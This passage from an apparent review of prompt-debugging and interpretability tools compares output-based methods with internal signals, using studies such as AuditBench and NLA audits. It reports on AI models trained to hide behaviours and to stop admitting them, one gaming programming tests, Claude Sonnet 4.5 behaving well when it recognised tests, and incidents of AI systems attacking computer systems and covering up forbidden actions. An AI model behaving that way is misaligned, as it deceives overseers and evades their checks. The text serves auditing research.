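An even simpler alternative is to rewrite the prompt once, before anyone has seen it fail. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested this on prompts that combine instructions, such as a word limit, a required heading and a ban on the word "however". They drew random sets of 1 to 20 instructions from a pool of 22 that a program can check. As the number of instructions rose from one to twenty, the share followed fell from about 96% for all three models to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

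Much of the loss came from instructions that interfere with each other. For each of the 231 possible pairs, Anand and Chattaraj calculated

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) · P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the rates at which the model follows each instruction, and P(A and B) is the rate at which it follows both in the same response. If a model follows each of two instructions 90% of the time, it should follow both 81% of the time. If it never follows both, the interaction is −0.81. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to follow together, such as answering in pure JSON and including a Markdown heading. Around a tenth of the remaining pairs failed much more often than expected. For example, a response can have exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, but the tested model never produced both.

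This diagnosis uses only the model's outputs. Looking inside the model might mislead the writer. If the model writes JSON and leaves out the heading, an attribution map could show that the heading instruction had little influence. The writer might then emphasise the heading, although no response could satisfy both the JSON and heading instructions. Reading the two instructions side by side reveals the conflict.

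To repair the prompts, Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of instructions in a single call. It grouped related instructions, merged those that overlapped, stated which should win in a conflict, and arranged everything as a numbered checklist. The rewriting model saw neither the failures nor the questions that the prompt would later have to answer. For sets of 8 to 20 instructions, the average change in the share of instructions followed was:

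| Model that received the rewritten prompt | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +11.0 | 7.9 to 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.3 | 1.2 to 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.2 | −4.7 to 2.2 |

Two controls suggest that the rewriting itself caused the gain. With twenty instructions, GPT-5-mini followed 20.4% of the original set and 32.2% after the rewrite. It followed 21.2% when Anand and Chattaraj only made the prompt longer, and 21.4% when they only sorted the instructions by type. For Sonnet, all three changes lowered the rate with twenty instructions. Lengthening the prompt reduced it from 62.7% to 48.6%, so a seemingly harmless edit can make a strong model follow fewer instructions.

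They repeated the test with small, medium and large models from three companies, using only the largest sets of instructions. The largest models changed least, by −2 to +4 points, while the smallest gained 6 to 9. But the ranking depends on the task. GPT-5-mini followed the fewest instructions when it gave advice, but nearly matched Sonnet when it wrote code.

Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini broke about two-thirds of twenty instructions, so there is plenty of room for a better method. But a neural debugger has to beat the generic rewrite on small models, which most studies of internal signals have used. If an editor with a heatmap raises a small model's compliance by ten points, a generic rewrite might have done the same. The generic rewrite helps stronger models little, so diagnosing the particular failure could be worth more there, though nobody has tested that.

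### Asking the model why it failed

A prompt writer can also ask the model to explain its own mistake. This takes one more message and works with any chatbot. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 24% of developers said they often or always debug with a model's explanations, and 41% thought better tools for this would be very or extremely helpful.

Models can report some facts about their internals that don't appear in the text. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a prompt with ten labelled positions. In some runs, they added the activation pattern for a concept at one position without changing the text. The model had to name that position, or answer "none" if it detected no change. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

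| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

All three models did far better than chance, but the conditions were favourable. Zou and colleagues used the concepts, layer and strength of change that had given the best accuracy in earlier trials. Even so, LLaMA reported a change in more than a third of the runs that had none. The models also had to identify where someone had inserted a pattern, whereas a prompt writer wants to know why the model's ordinary processing led to a comma.

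The study also shows how a model can fail to report information it has. A small group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When Zou and colleagues reset the first group to its values from an unmodified run, the model tended to answer "none" even if the later heads still supplied the position. So if a model reports nothing unusual in a prompt, that is weak evidence that nothing unusual happened.

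Training can also change such reports. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden habits, such as flattering every user. The models often reported these habits when asked directly. After further training against such reports, they kept the habits but reported them much less often. So a model's account of itself can be right, but a user can't tell from the account alone whether it is.

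A wrong explanation does little harm if the writer treats it as a guess and tests it. If the model attributes the comma to the Shakespearean style, the writer can check by removing the style from the prompt and running it once. A reading of the model's activations needs the same check, so it is worth the extra effort only if it identifies the right cause more often than the model's own explanation.

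### Audits as indirect evidence

Researchers have tested internal tools more thoroughly in audits, where an AI agent investigates a model trained to misbehave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave such agents NLAs, which describe activations in words. These agents found the underlying cause of one model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could also succeed without the data that had caused the misbehaviour, whereas agents in earlier work had needed it. The internal signal helped here, but the evidence comes from a single target model and from the company that developed NLAs.

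*AuditBench* covers many more targets but did not test NLAs. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that one of them described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each target and tool.

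| Extra tool | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for which the target writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies that begin with words chosen in advance | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a helper model to write a varied set of inputs and run the target on them. When the agent had to write these inputs itself, success fell back to about 35%, so much of the gain came from testing more, and more varied, inputs. The comparison is not quite fair, because the text that tools returned didn't count toward the 25,000-token limit. The best tool also worked well on the many targets that had learned their behaviour from documents, but helped much less with those that had learned it from example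 conversations.

Internal tools helped on some targets and hurt on others. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five of these tools, including a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. On the easiest group of targets, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the targets trained more effectively not to make admissions, the average was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower than with chat alone.

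One of the successes involved a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two tools that use only the model's outputs.

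Sheshadri and colleagues examined why good evidence so often failed to help, and found three problems that a neural debugger might share:

- **The agents neglected a tool or used it badly.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it.
- **Misleading results distracted them.** Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed up these false leads.
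- **They could not turn a clue into a hypothesis.** One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A person looking at a heatmap faces the same difficulty. Even if it correctly marks the word "commas", they still have to work out what the mark means and what to do about it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when they ran the study.

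### Finding a hidden behaviour is not fixing a prompt

An auditor has to search a huge range of possibilities to find out what the model is doing wrong, whereas a prompt writer can usually see the error in the response, as with the comma. The writer needs to find the cause and then a wording that removes it. An audit succeeds once the agent names the behaviour in a sentence, but prompt debugging succeeds only when the new prompt works on other inputs, so naming the cause correctly is at most half of the job.

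Audits probably also exaggerate the value of internal signals, because researchers trained the audited models to hide their behaviour. Activations add more when a model's answers are designed to mislead. Ordinary models haven't been trained to hide the reasons for their outputs, so comparing those outputs under slightly different prompts is more informative. A correct finding may also not concern the prompt at all. NLAs helped explain why Claude answered an English message in Russian, and the fault was in the training data.

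*AuditBench* may underestimate what a neural debugger could do. Its sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle read activations from 50 general-purpose prompts, not from the situation in which the target model misbehaved. A prompt writer could run the failing prompt and read activations at the token where the response goes wrong.

Researchers could easily adapt the design of *AuditBench* by planting faults in prompts instead of behaviours in models. The faults could include a contradictory rule, a misleading example or an instruction buried in the middle. Agents with and without internal tools would then repair the prompts, and programs like those of Anand and Chattaraj could check the results on new inputs. Agents can repeat the task hundreds of times, so a large test would be practical.

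### Studies with people

User studies have measured whether people like a display and whether they understand the model much more than whether they can repair a prompt. These outcomes need to be measured separately, because people can like a display that doesn't improve their understanding, and even those who understand the model may not be able to repair a prompt.

Dong and colleagues tested how much developers like a tool that colours the words of a prompt by importance. Ten developers used it for 20 minutes and rated its explanations on a scale from 1 to 5.

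| Task | Average rating | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an explanation is reasonable | 4.2 | 42 of 50 |
| Understand why the model misjudged a sentence | 3.8 | 27 of 40 |
| Shorten a prompt | 4.2 | 16 of 20 |

The study had no comparison group, so the ratings don't show whether the colours were better than no colours. The colours came from masking words and comparing outputs, so the study doesn't test internal signals. One participant asked to see the outputs of the altered prompts directly, because they might suggest improvements.

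The shortening task shows how a popular display can lead to a bad edit. One prompt asked for a Python function that checks whether all characters in a string are different, and ruled out augmented assignment (shorthand such as `x += 1`). The display showed this ban as having little importance. A participant deleted it, along with the sentence that described what the function should do, and kept the function's name. The shortened prompt no longer stated one of the user's requirements. An instruction may have little influence because the model is ignoring it, in which case the writer should strengthen it. Dong and colleagues report how helpful participants found the tool, but not how well the shortened prompts worked.

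Asking whether an explanation is "reasonable" also rewards displays that match what people already believe. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, show how far a model's reasons can be from a person's. For each token a code model writes, their method looks for a small set of earlier tokens that still leads to the same prediction. It then sorts these tokens into categories that programmers use, such as conditions or indentation. They compared the results with the reasons that 37 participants gave, using

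overlap = reasons named by both / reasons named by either

The overlap was 0.074 for completing code and 0.306 for writing tests. If a person and the model each named ten reasons and shared one, the overlap would be 1/19, or about 0.05. Participants still found the display informative, readable and useful. The display may be correct despite the small overlap, because the tiny code-completion model may have relied more on indentation than on logic. A faithful explanation can therefore look unreasonable, so plausibility ratings can't establish that an explanation is correct.

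*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well users of two tools understood language models. The PatchLens tool shows the logit lens as a grid of words and lets users perform activation patching by dragging a cell from one prompt to another. The other tool, Transformer Explainer, illustrates the parts of a transformer. The study randomly assigned 61 people without training in AI, 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer. On a 13-question quiz about how language models produce text, the PatchLens group averaged 7.4 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more, so the result is inconclusive but rules out a sizeable advantage for PatchLens.

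The *PatchLens* group answered fewer questions correctly but rated its own understanding slightly higher, at 3.5 out of 5 against 3.3. The difference in ratings could easily be due to chance, but the result is still a reason not to accept a user's feeling of insight as proof that a debugger works.

*PatchLens* got people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 Transformer Explainer users. But *PatchLens* can't show anything until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer starts with an example, and the *PatchLens* tutorial also encouraged people to try their own prompts. *PatchLens* users also reported somewhat less mental effort. Trying out prompts is a large part of debugging, but nobody in either group had to repair one.

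In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students, Lincroft and colleagues saw that nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts with the logit lens. But the students struggled to design experiments to test whether it held more generally. The same difficulty might get in the way of repairing a prompt, because the writer has to go from one failure to a rule that works on many new inputs.

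The study closest to everyday debugging is *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Beekman watched only eight participants, all engineers or researchers, investigate a model that summarised or simplified scientific papers. For 30 minutes, they used a toolkit that combined ordinary tests with three attribution methods, including AttnLRP. Beekman set no particular fault for them to fix, so the study describes how people work but doesn't count successes.

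Seven of the eight participants began by running the model and looking at its outputs and scores. Six described comparing runs, for instance before and after a prompt change, to find out what had made a difference. Participants used attribution mainly to check an impression they already had. One said that an attribution method had helped confirm that the model "was not really working well", which they had already suspected from the outputs.

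Six participants had to look up unfamiliar methods or scores, ask a language model about them, or get other outside help. Even when they knew what a method measured, they often didn't know what to do next. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same gap in AI agents. The participants received no lesson on the toolkit, so more time or training might have narrowed the gap. Beekman both designed the toolkit and analysed the sessions, and acknowledges that this may have influenced the findings.

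Developers want help finding the cause of a failure. Of those who rated the question in the survey by Liang and colleagues, 88% said they often or always need to know which part of a prompt might be responsible for its behaviour, and 85% said a tool for this would be very or extremely helpful. Some existing tools address this need, but the developers Liang and colleagues studied worked by hand, rereading the prompt or recalling it and relating it to the output. An attribution map fits this need better than any other internal signal.

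But developers gave equally high or higher ratings to needs that have nothing to do with a model's internals. Everyone who rated the question wanted help identifying the best version of a prompt overall, and 90% wanted to know whether their test examples were representative. Sometimes the fault also lies outside the prompt's wording. One developer's agent played a video game badly because the surrounding code fed it information about hidden levels. An attribution map might have highlighted that information, but the developer would still have had to fix the code.

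## Case reports: existing tools, their costs and who can use them

Sequence Salience shows developers which words influenced an output. Four other tools use different internal signals or change the model itself, and most of what is known about them comes from their makers. A maker's demonstration can show that a tool runs and that its display looks informative on a chosen example, but not that the tool leads to better prompts.

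Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, explain how easily a display can look informative when there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 spots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear active.

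Similar errors occur in AI research, where attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random parameters and have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative.

### TeaLeaves

TeaLeaves comes closest to the attention heatmap that many people would expect from a neural debugger. The user marks regions of a prompt, such as the role description, the rules and the examples. The tool records how much attention each region receives in each layer, averaged over the heads, and compares versions of the prompt. One natural way to calculate this for a region R is

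attention to R in a layer = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_{j∈R} a_h(j)

where H is the number of heads in the layer and a_h(j) is the weight that head h gives to token j.

The before-and-after example for TeaLeaves shows tidier attention curves after an edit, but the new prompt could still produce worse responses. To check whether it does, a user would have to run both versions on the same inputs and score the results.

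Curves can also change just because a prompt is shorter. Suppose the heads in one layer put 80% of their attention on the start marker and spread the rest evenly over 400 other tokens. A 20-token rule among them receives 1% of the attention. If the writer deletes 200 unrelated tokens, the rule receives 2%, even though the remaining tokens still share that attention evenly.

A good control would be a second edit that removes the same number of tokens elsewhere in the prompt. Users could also follow the advice of Méloux and colleagues and plot the curves for a model with random parameters. If those curves become tidier too, the improvement comes from the prompt's layout and isn't evidence of how a trained model uses the rules.

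TeaLeaves also shares the problems of other heatmaps that average over heads, so it is most useful for suggesting which region to test next.

### nla-audit and the loan officer

nla-audit is a prompt debugger that agairola built in five days. It uses the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic published on 7 May 2026. The tool shows a model's response with each token underlined in colour, and describes the activation at whichever token the user selects. A disagreement between the description and the response is a reason to suspect the prompt.

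In the main example, Llama 3.3 70B acts as a loan officer deciding whether to approve an unsecured $50,000 loan to start a business. The applicant has a credit score of 800 and has been in the current job for six months. The prompt also describes the applicant as "a long-time customer of our bank". The model recommends conditional approval, citing the credit score and the established relationship.

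According to the descriptions, the model was going along with what the prompt seemed to suggest. The tool flagged six of the 20 generated tokens for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Then agairola removed the remark about loyalty, told the model to apply the bank's standard policy and ignore customer relationships, and asked it to name the criterion behind its decision. This time the model declined the loan, and the tool flagged no tokens.

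The rewrite may well be an improvement, but the example is poor evidence that the tool works:

- **The demonstration uses stored data.** It gives the same result every time. One description refers to the first version of the prompt and remarks that the rewrite "removed the sycophancy lever". An NLA receives a single activation and knows nothing of an earlier prompt, so someone probably wrote or edited at least some of these texts for the demonstration.
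- **Some flags break the tool's own rule.** Descriptions of the first ten tokens of a response are unreliable, so nla-audit is supposed to leave them out of its count. Yet the two flags that agairola describes in detail are on the first token and about five tokens later.
- **The new decision relies on a rule that isn't in the prompt.** One description refers to a policy threshold, which agairola gives as 24 months in the current job. Neither version of the prompt states such a threshold. If the model did apply one, it made it up, and the most important edit would be to include the bank's actual policy.
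- **The rewrite changed several things at once.** A simpler test would delete only the remark about loyalty and run both versions on many loan applications. If approvals fell, the remark mattered, and nobody would need to read an activation to know it.

The flags are weak evidence even with live data, because they are keyword matches. The sycophancy flag appears whenever a description mentions accommodation, agreement or following the prompt's framing. agairola chose keywords that catch many cases but also raise many false alarms. If each description had a 5% chance of containing such a word by accident, and the tokens were independent, a 20-token response would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so one accidental match could produce several flags in a row.

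To filter out bad descriptions, nla-audit compares the original activation h with the reconstruction ĥ:

confidence = cos(h, ĥ) = (h · ĥ) / (‖h‖ ‖ĥ‖)

By default, it leaves descriptions with a score below 0.7 out of the flag count and hides those below 0.5. But the cosine can be high even when a reconstruction contains nothing specific to the token. Suppose the average activation is (10, 0) and the activation at one token is (10, 3). A reconstructor that always returns the average would score 0.96, but the fraction of variance explained, which is calculated after subtracting the average, would be zero. agairola warns that a description can be wrong even with a high score, and advises users to treat it as a hypothesis.

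In Anthropic's own test, auditing agents with NLAs found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

### Silico and Clarity: repairing the model

Two companies offer tools for fixing the model instead of the prompt. Goodfire introduced Silico in April 2026 for teams that train or adapt models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a model's internals, as well as diagnostic checks for problems such as undertraining. A team might find that its model relies on an accidental pattern in the data, then change the data or the training objective.

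Goodfire presents these as capabilities but gives no success rates, so readers can't tell from its description how often a diagnosis is right. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with the company's technology chief Dan Balsam, also covers Predictive Data Debugging. This method estimates which concepts a round of training is likely to affect, so that a team can correct the data before training.

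Guide Labs launched the chatbot Clarity in June 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced its underlying model, which has 8 billion parameters and contains a layer of concepts with readable labels. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* explains that every prediction has to pass through these concepts. This avoids one weakness of sparse autoencoders, which only approximate a finished model's activations, but a label can still be too broad or wrong.

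*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) demonstrates the chatbot with two examples. In the first, the user asks about African fauna and gets an answer about land animals. The user then searches for "marine", selects the concept "Marine Sea Life" and amplifies it, and the new answer includes many fish. Plant and Guo acknowledge that editing the prompt can often achieve the same thing. Adding "including fish" would be an obvious edit here.

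They make a stronger case for suppressing concepts. When they asked the model to describe a computer scientist, it described a man. After they suppressed "Person-Role Nouns", the description was gender-neutral. They conclude that this gives more confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring, but a single description can't establish that. The model may have stopped using gendered words while still rating men and women differently. A suitable test would be to give the model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

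Clarity can't yet show which parts of the prompt influenced an answer, which is what a prompt debugger needs most. Plant and Guo list this as an upcoming feature. The chatbot shows passages from the training data that resemble a chosen part of its answer, but the resemblance doesn't mean those passages caused it.

There is a good case for repairing the model when many differently worded prompts fail in the same way. Editing a prompt fixes only that prompt, whereas better training can fix the fault for everyone who uses the model. Rewording can't fix some faults, such as Granite's with GraphQL queries, and others lie in the training data, as when Claude answered an English message in Russian. A company that runs a public chatbot also can't edit what its users type, so it may want to suppress a concept no matter what they ask for.

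Editing the prompt is better than changing the model when the fault is confined to one application. The writer can read the edit, test it within minutes and undo it. A changed model may behave differently on every other prompt, including those that worked before, so its owner has to test far more. Requirements that vary from one request to the next, such as a ban on commas in one itinerary, also belong in the prompt rather than in the model's training.

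Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution. If one test of a prompt costs a cent, $1,000 pays for 100,000 tests. A team that trains its own models may still find Silico cheap by comparison, since Goodfire's staffed research projects can cost more than a million dollars.

### Access to a model's internals

Most people who write prompts use closed models such as Claude or GPT through an interface that returns text and sometimes token probabilities. They can't read activations or attention weights, calculate gradients or steer the model. Each of the four tools is therefore limited to certain models and users.

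| Tool | Models it can inspect | Access |
|---|---|---|
| TeaLeaves | Open-weight models that expose their attention weights | Users run the model themselves |
| nla-audit | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Free code, with a free hosted service for the NLAs |
| Silico | Models that the customer trains or adapts | By request; Goodfire plans special prices for safety researchers |
| Clarity | Steerling-8B | By invitation |

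Verdantix, a market research firm, also lists a version of Silico that individual researchers can download for macOS. Larger customers can install it on their own infrastructure.

Having a model's parameters isn't enough to use nla-audit, because each NLA works with only one model. For example, the NLA for Llama 3.3 doesn't work with Llama 3.1. Each NLA also covers a single layer, such as layer 53 in Llama 3.3 70B, so a user who suspects that a ban was lost in an early layer can't use it to check. Training an NLA for another model or layer requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, which most prompt writers can't do.

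### Memory, speed and architecture

Inspecting a model locally takes about 21 GB of memory if it has 8 billion parameters and about 69 GB if it has 32 billion. Most of that memory holds the parameters, which take up 16 GB and 64 GB at two bytes each. The smaller model fits on a high-end consumer graphics card with 24 GB, while the larger one needs a data-centre card or several consumer cards.

Long prompts can require much more if a tool stores every attention weight. Each head has a table with one row and one column per token, so the memory needed is

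layers × heads per layer × tokens² × bytes per weight

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For a prompt of 12,000 tokens, storing every head's attention table at two bytes per weight would take about 295 GB. Averaging over the heads in each layer reduces this to about 9 GB but hides what single heads do. If the location of an error is known, a debugger can store only the row for the position just before it, which takes about 25 MB and keeps every head separate.

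The tool still has to obtain that row of attention weights. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention processes the table in small blocks and never stores the full table, which is a large part of why it is fast. A tool can switch to slower code that stores the weights, or save the queries and keys and recalculate only the rows it needs. Methods that read activations from the residual stream don't have this problem.

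Some language models have no table of attention weights. RWKV, for example, is a recurrent network that carries information forward in a fixed-size state, which it updates at every token. It has no direct counterpart to an attention heatmap, but it still has activations and gradients. *candle-mi*, a software library for examining models, supports two versions of RWKV alongside ordinary transformers. A debugger built on activations could thus work with more kinds of model than one built on attention, but it would need different code for each kind.

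NLAs are also slow because, as Anthropic notes, they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they read. At 200 tokens per description, describing one activation for each token of a 500-token response would take 100,000 tokens. One inspection with nla-audit takes 30 to 50 seconds, mostly because of the hosted service, which accepts about two requests per second. This is acceptable for studying one stubborn failure, but a writer could test several rewordings of the prompt in the same time.

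### Does a diagnosis transfer to a closed model?

Users of closed models could inspect a failing prompt on an open-weight model, edit it there, and use the new version on the closed one. agairola first planned nla-audit as a way for companies to audit Claude or GPT by inspecting Llama, but dropped the idea because Llama's activations only provide information about Llama. The tool still relies on the weaker assumption that a prompt that misleads Llama will probably mislead Claude in the same way. agairola calls the early support for this assumption "anecdote, not data".

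A diagnosis transfers to a closed model only if that model makes the same mistake for the same reason and responds to the same edit. A user can check the mistake and the response to the edit by running the prompt, but can't check the reason.

Findings from one model may not transfer to another. The checklist rewrite that Anand and Chattaraj tested helped GPT-5-mini but not Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tan and colleagues found that most of the wrong preferences disappeared even between small and large Qwen models, which are much more alike than Llama and Claude. But a contradiction between two rules is in the prompt itself, so it should cause trouble for any model. Faults of that kind are probably more likely to transfer than one model's tendency to underweight an instruction.

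A direct test would measure

transfer gain = P(edit works on closed model | works on open model) − P(edit works on closed model | fails on open model)

Suppose researchers try 100 edits on prompts that fail on both an open model and a closed one. Fifty edits work on the open model, and 30 of those also work on the closed one. Of the other 50, 25 work on the closed model. The transfer gain is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so success on the open model would be only a weak guide. Without the second group, the 60% success rate might look like strong evidence of transfer.

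Even a high gain would show only that edits transfer from the open model to the closed one. To justify using internal signals, the researchers would also need to compare edits based on the open model's activations with edits based on its outputs. Until someone does this, a diagnosis from an open-weight model is best used as a source of ideas to try on the closed one.

### Where laboratories direct the work

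Companies that train closed models can read the models' activations, so these companies' priorities largely determine which methods mature. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from near-complete reverse-engineering over the past year. Smith and colleagues recommend measuring progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. They regret judging sparse autoencoders in 2024 mainly by how sparse they were and how accurately they rebuilt activations, because they couldn't tell from the scores what the method was good for. Developers of a prompt debugger could make the same mistake if they improved how its heatmaps look without counting how many prompts get repaired.

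Smith and colleagues also advocate "method minimalism", which means starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when those fail. For prompt debugging, this would mean rewording the prompt and comparing outputs before using any neural debugger.

Their main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had behaved perfectly in tests of misconduct, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between activations that did and did not reflect this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran:

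h′ = h − s · (h_aware − h_unaware)

Here s sets the strength. The rate of misconduct rose from 0% to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the announcement, stresses that the successful method used the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts, without any ambitious reverse-engineering. Prompt writers with an open-weight model could compare a working prompt with a failing one in a similar way, but the result would be a change to the activations rather than a new wording.

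In the discussion of the announcement, one critic of the new approach argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody can plan them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability research now has to compete with black-box methods, which don't require the extra work of looking inside a model, so only work that improves a score will survive. It counts NLAs as a failure by both standards, because users can't trace which part of an activation led to a description and the description may be false. This is a reasonable warning about basic science, but the comparison with black-box methods is fair for prompt debugging, since the writer wants a working prompt and has to put in whatever effort it takes to get one.

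Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a shift from trying to fully understand neural networks towards work that could improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. The team's two main practical aims are to detect misconduct that a model doesn't mention in its text and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

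One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This affects prompt writers too, many of whom read a model's reasoning to find out how it understood an instruction. If the reasoning shows less of the computation, internal signals become more useful by comparison, although outputs are still as easy to test.

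Another reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" or which factors in its context drove its decisions. Finding those factors is very close to prompt debugging. OpenAI seems to want similar help. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

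Investigators inside a lab can rerun the exact model, read any layer and search the training data. They can also retrain the model once they find the cause of a problem, so they have little need to turn a finding into a better prompt. Outside users depend on what the labs release. Anthropic has published the code for NLAs and HeadVis, but the only access it gives outsiders to its own models' internals is a HeadVis demonstration covering some of Claude Haiku 3.5's attention heads.
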